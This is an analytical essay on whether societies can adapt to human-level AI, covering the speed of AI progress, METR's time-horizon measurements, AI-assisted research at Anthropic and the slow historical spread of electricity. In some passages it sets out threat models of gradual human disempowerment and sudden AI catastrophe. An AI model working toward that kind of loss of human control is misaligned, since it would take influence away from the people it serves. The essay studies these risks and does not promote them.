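# Human-level AI and slowly changing humans: whether they could coexist, and the social risks of a fast transition

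## The question and the argument in five steps

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do. Economists, sociologists and AI safety researchers disagree about what would happen to a society that widely used such systems, and much of the disagreement is about speed. AI systems improve within months, while skills, laws and customs take years or generations to change, and human biology takes far longer. A society could therefore come to depend on AI well before adapting to it.

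That worry contains two questions, and their answers can differ. The first is whether serious damage would result from the transition, the period in which AI spreads through work, government and private life until its effects settle. The second is whether the state that follows would be stable.

A country with a million clerks could hand their work over to software quickly or slowly. In one scenario, the change takes three years and brings mass layoffs, riots and the fall of two governments. But voters keep political control. They tax the new industry, use the revenue to pay themselves a pension, and vote out the next government that tries to cut it. In another scenario, the change takes forty years and nobody loses a job, because offices stop hiring as clerks retire. The pension is generous from the start. By the end, though, the state gets its revenue from machines and uses machines to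 run its offices and police, so a minister can cut the pension with little consequence. The fast transition is terrible to live through but ends better than the slow one, which leaves citizens dependent on the goodwill of people who no longer need them.

Past technology offers partial cases of the first kind. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that displacement often came before widespread benefit when industry mechanised. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that automate, reports that earlier transitions often reabsorbed displaced workers at higher wages in the end. It also reports that in past episodes of displacement, workers recovered only part of their lost income, by the model's measure. Both can be true if the higher wages come late or go to other people.

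### What the terms mean

Many authors call human-level AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. "Human-level" describes the skill of a single copy, and equal skill does not give people and machines an equal position. Suppose a program drafts contracts exactly as well as a good lawyer. Its owner can start a thousand copies tonight and switch them off tomorrow, while another lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. If each copy also costs less to run than the lawyer costs to feed and house, the fee the lawyer can charge falls towards a sum nobody can live on. For a similar reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as automatable only when AI matches human researchers at an equal cost. The definition of human-level AI used here leaves speed, cost and number of copies open, because much of the dispute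 is about them.

Adaptation means the changes in skills, habits, laws and organisations that people make to adjust to a new technology. Human law, morality and institutions developed in a world without AI, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, and they will have to adjust to a world of both humans and AI. The paper proposes that developers and institutions keep monitoring how AI systems affect society after release and reassessing which uses need restriction, because a one-time certificate would settle the matter too early. On this view, adaptation includes restricting the technology as well as getting used to it.

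Coexistence means a lasting state in which people keep their livelihoods and real influence, as well as their lives, while human-level AI is in general use. An arrangement is stable if it tends to return after a disturbance. The pension in the first imaginary country is stable because voters put it back. The pension in the second country may last a long time, but only because nobody has tested it.

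Social degradation is a lasting, measurable decline in health, skills, trust, social ties or political order across a population. This definition is meant to exclude a bad year for employment or a change in manners that older people dislike.

### The argument for danger

No single author makes the whole argument. The version here is a reconstruction from several, some of whom would accept only parts of it.

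1. AI improves faster than people and institutions change.
2. The improvements reach society nearly as fast as developers make them.
3. Change that outruns adaptation does lasting harm.
4. Even after a smooth transition, institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them.
5. Neither resistance nor pacing (deliberately setting the speed of AI development or use) will correct this in time.

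The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states the first step plainly. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The report gives an example of how rules can fall behind. Some rules use the amount of computing power used to train a model to determine which developers must manage risks. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power while they answer, so a threshold on training may miss models it was meant to cover.

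This step allows for institutions to improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) answers the objection that institutions will adapt by arguing that they can improve and still fall behind. If an inspectorate doubles its capacity in three years while its workload doubles every year, it ends up with eight times the work and only twice the capacity. Even keeping pace may not be enough if the safeguards were too weak at the start. However, this argument requires measuring institutions and AI on the same scale, and it is hard to see what unit would apply to both a parliament and a language model.

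Step 2 is a separate claim that is easy to overlook. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, distinguishes what AI can do from what firms use it for. Let *s* be the share of tasks that AI could technically do, and *d* the share of those that firms have actually handed over. The share of all tasks that is automated is then *d* × *s*. If AI could do 60 per cent of tasks and firms have automated a tenth of those, 6 per cent of all tasks are automated. In the model, *d* rises along an S-shaped curve, because firms have to integrate the systems, check their quality, settle who is liable and reorganise. *d* may therefore rise slowly even though progress in the laboratory raises *s* at once.

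How fast *d* rises also matters for the third step. In the same model, institutions have time to absorb displaced workers if adoption is slow, but may not if it is fast. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that a faster transition does more harm, and they mention that some economists read the "China Shock", the surge of Chinese imports into American markets, this way. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that deeper automation makes wealth concentrate faster as well as further, which shortens the period in which a government can intervene cheaply. But the simulation builds in a link between concentration and capital's share of income, so this result illustrates a mechanism and isn't evidence that the economy works that way.

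Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue more broadly in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that societies have always run on inconsistent values and patched-together rules, and managed because change was slow enough to leave a margin for error. AGI, they argue, speeds up change and removes that margin. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* warns, "Society isn't ready for AGI-level systems." All of this is theory or warning. Whether fast change has in fact done lasting harm has to be checked against the historical record.

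Step 4, which is not about speed, is the core of what Jan Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation in the economy, the state and culture. States and firms have looked after people partly because they needed their work, and the fear is that they will stop when they no longer need it. No machine has to seize power for this to happen, which distinguishes it from the sudden catastrophe that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, warns about.

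The usual argument for step 5 is competition. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the idea, says that those who hand more over to AI win at every level against those who hand over less. A firm that keeps its human staff out of principle loses its customers to one that doesn't, so competition eliminates those who resist. This argument is strong for one firm among many, but weaker against a law that binds all of them.

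The steps support two conclusions. Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 together support the conclusion that the transition is dangerous, because AI moves fast, it affects society quickly, the speed does harm and nobody slows it down. Steps 4 and 5 support the conclusion that the outcome is unstable, even if the change takes a century, provided that AI eventually replaces people. Showing that AI spreads slowly therefore answers only the first argument.

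The two cases also depend on different numbers of steps. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the steps were independent, the four-step case would have about a 41 per cent chance of holding and the two-step case 64 per cent. These figures only illustrate how doubt adds up, because the steps are not independent (quick diffusion makes both lasting harm and late correction more likely). Step 5 is the one most worth challenging, since both cases depend on it.

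### How often people make this argument

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides a rough count. The researchers collected transcripts of all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a long-form interview programme that has featured many AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind them, and a third model reconciled the results, producing 1,943 conclusions. For three topics, including employment, the researchers then had the models sort the chains of reasoning by causal mechanism.

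Five of the 37 pessimistic chains in the employment catalogue, each from a different speaker, follow the pattern "disruption outpaces institutional adaptation". In these chains, AI disrupts jobs and skills quickly and at scale, schools and retraining schemes are slower or unprepared, and workers are left with nowhere to go. The only more common pessimistic mechanism, with six chains, is that the gains from AI concentrate among a few. Five optimistic chains, also from five speakers, reach the opposite conclusion, that retraining and policy will manage the transition as they did in earlier revolutions.

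Of the 115 pessimistic chains on existential risk, eleven have technology advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and nine have AI advancing faster than safety work and foresight. These are closely related, but they end in catastrophe rather than slow social damage. Step 4 is much rarer. Its nearest match in the employment catalogue is a single chain, in which capitalism abandons the median worker once their labour is worth too little.

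One host's guests are a poor sample of expert opinion, and some of these conversations took place years before today's systems existed. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, which suggests that the extraction is reliable. Their review did not cover the sorting of chains into mechanisms, on which the counts depend. That sorting was checked by comparing two models' judgements, and both models supported 92 per cent of the final employment mechanisms.

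Knowing what the guests disagree about is perhaps more useful than knowing how many hold each view. When optimists and pessimists about employment contradict each other, 48 per cent of the root disagreements are about forecasts, 38 per cent about causes, under 8 per cent about present facts and under 7 per cent about values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI and automation to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether displacement corrects itself without deliberate policy, and how much is owed to the people hurt by a transition that is good on average.

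### Who rejects which step

In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, the computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the alarming form of step 1 because he expects AI capabilities to develop gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up.

The best-known critics of step 2 are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society over decades, as earlier general technologies did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the speed of this spread as one of the main points on which forecasts differ, and describes the current evidence as mixed.

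Makrehchi disputes the word "lasting" in step 3, because new norms and institutions eventually made past disruptions governable. He accepts that AI might be different and proposes a test. AI resembles earlier disruptions if labour markets, education and law adjust to it within years, but probably not if it overwhelms them within months.

Fewer people openly reject step 4. But two of the podcast guests think a basic income would make mass displacement acceptable, and anyone who thinks this has to reject step 4, because they are relying on the state to keep paying people whose work it no longer needs.

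Against step 5, Cunningham and colleagues list political and social barriers that could stop an acceleration "in its tracks", including local opposition that led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would check it, so society slides into disaster without any serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, which would make permanent disempowerment less likely. But he thinks the largest disruptions may come from conflict that people start because they expect advanced AI, before the technology itself has done much. In that case, the same resistance that improves the outcome would make the transition rougher.

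## How fast people, institutions and AI change

Step 1 holds that AI improves faster than people and institutions change. For human biology this is easy to show. Breeders predict how quickly selection changes a trait with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the parents' average lies above the average of their whole generation. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. The response, R, is how far the average moves in one generation. If a trait has a heritability of 0.5 and parents average 0.1 standard deviations above their generation, the next generation averages 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 standard deviations higher. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation, which for men's height is about 7 centimetres, would take 20 generations, or 500 to 600 years, of selection in the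 same direction.

Slow genetic change matters less than it seems, because people adapt mainly by learning. Within a few decades of the first cars, people had learned to drive, surfaced the roads and written traffic laws, with much the same genes as their great-grandparents.

### Culture

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in things people made, among them arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes and longhouses, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He expressed both in darwins. If a trait averages x₁ at one time and x₂ at a later time, and t is the time between them in millions of years, the rate is

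(ln x₂ − ln x₁) / t

One darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years.

Rates of cultural and biological change both look faster when measured over shorter intervals, so comparing their plain averages would mislead. A pot wall that thickens for ten years and then thins back to its original width over the next ten shows a high rate over each decade but none over the full twenty years. Perreault therefore used a statistical model to compare culture and biology over equal intervals. Over a month, both change by about 1 per cent. Over a year, a typical animal trait changes by 1.4 per cent and a typical technology by 2.2 per cent. Over a thousand years, the figures are about 6 and 42 per cent.

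So culture changes faster, but by less than one might guess, and Perreault is unsure how far a result about pots and arrowheads applies to norms, institutions or politics. His cultural rates may also be too low, since archaeologists struggle to tell very fast cultural change from the arrival of a different people. Averages also hide bursts of change, and *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a stone-tool record in which long periods of little change alternate with sudden shifts.

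Comparisons between AI and other kinds of change can mislead if they cover intervals of different lengths. For example, comparing AI's progress over the past six months with legal change over the past century makes the gap in speed look larger than it would over equal intervals.

### Institutions

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the delay between a material change and the adjustment of customs and institutions to it. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by the late nineteenth century, but most states left the injured to sue their employers until the 1910s, when compensation laws spread. Alvin Toffler applied the idea to individuals in *Future Shock* (1970), arguing that too much change in too short a time leaves people disoriented and stressed, even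 when they welcome the changes.

Lawmaking has already lagged behind AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while negotiators were still working on the text, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

However, laws sometimes come before the technology they govern. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, before anyone had cloned a person. States can also move fast in an emergency. American carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942, about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction, giving ministers sweeping powers. British regulators authorised a vaccine that December, less than a year after scientists published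 the virus's genome.

These cases show that slowness is partly a choice. Consultation, hearings and appeals take time because people want them to, and governments will suspend them when people are frightened. But in 1942 and 2020 everybody could see the danger, and governments mostly used tools they already had, such as orders, borders and money. A slow loss of skills or political influence involves no event like Pearl Harbor that makes the danger obvious. So the emergency cases weaken step 1 where AI does sudden, visible harm, but not where the harm is gradual.

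### Measuring AI progress

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by the research nonprofit METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which that predicted chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the difficulty of the work, measured in human time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

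Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates of how long a task successive models can complete. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 managed 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold in 35 months, or a doubling every four to five months.

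Other estimates of the doubling time differ somewhat. METR's older estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a figure of four months.

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks available, the suite can't show where its ability ends. Yet using 5 or 66 hours in the calculation above changes the doubling time only to about 5.6 or 3.5 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026),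 a fuller reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The trend itself could still be off if METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update of 20 November 2026, also described those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers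 can train a model on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers automatically, but it is much harder to check the choice of a research direction this way.

### What the doublings mean for a government

Over a four-year term of office, the time horizon would grow about 116-fold if it doubled every seven months (6.9 doublings) and about 4,100-fold if it doubled every four months (12 doublings). Starting from 12 hours, the slower trend would end at tasks that take a person about eight months of full-time work, and the faster one at tasks that take nearly 25 years. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long, but if one does, a government elected on one set of assumptions about AI would face something very different before the next election.

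Society would not have changed 116-fold, let alone 4,100-fold, because doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete doesn't double their importance. Going from two seconds to four made no practical difference, while a later doubling might let a firm do without a department. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. No firm would keep a payroll system that failed every other month.

METR gives further reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well. The tasks cover few fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, already called its link to real-world impact unclear.

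A doubling of AI's time horizon every four months is about two million darwins, more than three times the fastest cultural rate in Perreault's data, which is for the length of iron and steel projectile points in Saskatchewan. This comparison means little, because task length and projectile point length are unrelated quantities. The horizons do establish the direction of step 1. On work that a computer can check, AI has improved enormously in less time than Europe took to pass one law. How much of that improvement reaches offices and homes depends on adoption.

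### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, AI would improve even faster than these trends. The effect depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next takes six months and the one after that three, and the total development time never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, the two doublings cancel and every generation takes twelve months.

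In November 2026 METR reported on the first outside investigation of this kind at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. After eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up (reported in Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

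The report alarmed people who already expected trouble. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all. The report also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who, according to thezvi, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

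Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for Anthropic's speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on the judgement of METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

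The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may be weaker than it sounds. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress has only doubled, so either people overrate the help they get or something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments, limits the research. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within twelve months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in the latest one. Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers, who remained in charge.

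The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give AI less of the credit for the acceleration. In their analysis, which Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam himself objects that real research work is messier than a benchmark. He calculates that AI agents doing such work succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart and general capability scores give durations more than 30 times as long.

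OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents had done on tasks half as long, which implies that the length of task they could handle at a success rate of about 23 per cent more than doubled in seven months. This doesn't really conflict with Naam, who requires 80 per cent reliability, because agents are taking on much longer work but still failing at a lot of it. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, and OpenAI describes humans as still central to the research.

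AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but apparently nobody has shown publicly that the process can run without people. Step 1 of the argument doesn't require that, because a steady seven-month doubling is already too fast for most legislatures to keep up with. Recursive self-improvement would determine how far behind they fall.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask what would happen if AI that could do the work of human researchers drove a century of technological progress in a decade. They imagine the past hundred years compressed into ten, with people still thinking and deciding at their usual speed. If the compressed century started in 1925, Calvin Coolidge would have to deal with nuclear fission, the atomic and hydrogen bombs, electronic computers and the contraceptive pill before his presidency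 ended in March 1929. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would accelerate more than decision-making. Research can speed up if AI does it, but children still take eighteen years to grow up and voters still wait for elections. People would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including some with no precedent, such as what rights to give digital minds or how to divide resources in space. They also argue that people could not leave all of these decisions to well-behaved superintelligent AI, because some would come before it exists.

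The weak point is the assumption about technology. Much of the last century's progress needed factories, clinical trials and years of use before anyone understood its effects, and abundant AI thinking doesn't remove those delays. If they hold, a century of progress might take thirty years, which would give institutions more time to adapt, though they would gain less time for changes that arrive as software. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that AI could bring much better tools for governing, which would help institutions adapt faster.

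### Changing people instead

Human enhancement would be another way to narrow the gap. In embryo selection, which works directly on genes, doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, use each one's DNA to estimate how it would score on a trait, and implant the one with the highest estimate. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selecting for cognitive ability with the methods of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average over a randomly chosen embryo. That is a sixth of a standard deviation, more than three generations' worth of the selection in the example above, but only for families who use it. Better genetic prediction would raise the gain but wouldn't shorten childhood. A child born in 2028 will reach voting age in 2046, and a seven-month doubling time would allow about 31 doublings in those 18 years.

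Methods that work on adults would avoid that wait. But existing stimulants have modest effects on healthy people, and brain implants have so far mostly helped people with paralysis or other serious conditions regain ordinary abilities. AI might speed up the research, but new implants would still need years of trials in human patients. Even making every legislator much cleverer would not remove most of the delay in a parliament, which is slow largely because its members disagree and have to answer to people who also disagree. If enhancement comes at all, it will probably come too late for a transition that takes years, and could matter only in one that takes generations.

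## How fast AI reaches ordinary life

A better model changes an office only once people there use it, and step 2 of the argument assumes that this happens quickly. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will take decades. They use "normal" for technologies like electricity and the internet, so they do expect AI to transform the economy, but slowly, however fast the models improve.

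### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* illustrates them with programming:

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | Companies build code editors on top of the models | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
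| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and are careful where mistakes are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Each team gets software made for it alone | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A capable AI agent can still be unreliable, and its test score may not show this. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, gives the example of an agent that scores 70 per cent on a test. If it succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, a firm can hand those tasks over and keep the rest. If it fails three times in ten on any task, without warning, somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately for models released over about two years, and found that it rose by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply.

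Caution slows the third stage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals test new tools slowly after experiences like that.

Slow adoption also holds back invention, because some systems can learn only from use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for failures to happen in the real world, and how people may not want to be test subjects. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, AlphaZero needed three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have taken about two decades.

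*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving took so long because today's AI needs far more data than a person does, and that this could change. That is a fair point about learning, but regulators would still have reason to demand long trials of an AI that learns quickly. A town can tolerate a new driver because that driver's mistakes are limited to one car, while a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake on every street.

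Narayanan and Kapoor expect the fourth stage, adaptation, to take decades. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said it had not really started, even in software engineering.

He also said the framework holds only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The original essay went further, presenting its argument as valid even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic make recursive self-improvement look less remote than it did in 2025.

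It is hard to tell how large a concession the exception is. Narayanan still says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for instance, often needs trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. If such obstacles generally set the pace, faster AI research shouldn't change the timetable much. But if faster research could change it greatly, cleverer AI must be able to remove some of those obstacles, as the critics have been saying.

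### Why electric motors took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. The economic historian David (1990) used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Edison introduced his light bulb in 1879, and central power stations opened in New York and London soon afterwards. Yet around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

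A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts lost power along the way, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and put machines where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. They gained little, because the factory still worked the same way.

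The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and a mechanic could stop one for repair without stopping the others. But this required new buildings, which architects and engineers first had to learn to design. An owner whose steam plant still made money had little reason to scrap it, so growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, electrified first. David estimates that the spread of electric motors accounts for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

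Steam power was also slow to bring gains. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's 19th-century gains came only after 1830. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to have much effect on the whole.

In his keynote, Narayanan compares AI agents that companies sell as "drop-in replacements" for workers to the motors that the first factory owners attached to their old shafts. A law firm that gives its drafting to an agent but keeps the same meetings, approvals and hourly billing has done roughly the same.

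### Newer technologies arrive sooner

Forty years may be too long an estimate for a newer technology. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to go from invention to first use in 166 countries, covering the period from 1820 to 2003. The average lag was 45 years, but it was much shorter for newer technologies. Steam and motor ships took over a century on average, while the personal computer and the internet took less than twenty years.

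An adoption lag measures when a technology arrives, not how much people then use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later studied the two separately and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but falling further behind in how much they used them. AI seems to show both patterns. ChatGPT was available in much of the world within months, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts adoption at over 50 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and under 10 per cent in many lower-income economies.

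How fast AI seems to have spread also depends on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares AI with electricity, the personal computer and the internet by matching their milestones. It dates the personal computer's breakthrough to the microprocessor of 1971 and its mass standard to the IBM PC of 1981. For AI, the matching dates are 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, and 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Both intervals are ten years, so AI looks exceptionally fast only when measured from ChatGPT's release. The paper describes AI's spread at work as fast but not unprecedented.

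### Where the factory comparison may fail

Factories needed wires, power stations and new buildings to use electricity, whereas AI runs on computers, phones and networks that people already have. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 per cent of students at an elite American college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The students already owned the devices, and the basic service was free.

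Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people now get new AI capabilities at once, and in their guide they say they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is moving fast as a cognitive bias. A household in the 1990s could put off the internet until computers became cheaper, but today anyone who hears of a new use for AI has to decide straight away whether to try it. Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day.

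The AI Futures Project disputes the premise about caution, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative institutions, while the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can use ChatGPT on their phones immediately. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

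Those figures are too far apart to describe the same behaviour. "Clinical decision-making" could cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment, and the samples may differ too. Both figures are compatible with doctors often consulting AI while hospitals leave the diagnosis, and the liability, with the doctor. So the critics are probably right that staff can get round an institution's caution by using AI as an adviser, but replacing the doctor would still need the institution's agreement.

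The AI Futures Project does not think hours of use measure importance. It cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and one consultation with an AI could shape a national policy. It gives the example of the 2025 tariff formula, which the Trump administration was suspected of taking from a chatbot, but the administration denied this. If a few powerful users matter most, averages across millions of firms miss much of the risk. Those averages still matter for the question here because most people will experience the transition through their jobs, schools and doctors.

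The most serious objection is that AI might make reorganisation less necessary or much faster. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to restructure jobs around them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar view, in which advanced systems learn at work and solve their own deployment problems. Engineers took decades to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors. A capable AI agent might do similar work in months, for example by studying how an insurance office handles claims, finding the steps that nobody needs, and writing the missing software.

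People would still have to accept the agent's plan. It can propose that a hospital merge two departments, but it can't make the staff, the insurers and the regulator agree, or take the blame if a patient dies. Better designs alone would not modernise air traffic control either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

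New firms can adopt AI more easily because they have no old departments to merge, just as a new factory in 1915 had no steam engine to scrap. If they are cheaper, they can take customers from firms that never reorganise. *Lab vs. Life* mentions nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. New firms can compete with established ones in software or marketing, but much less easily in medicine, where the law decides who may treat patients. The forty-year precedent is therefore least reliable in industries where anyone can start a competing business.

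### What the adoption figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. Growth then sped up, and OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and about 900 million in February 2026.

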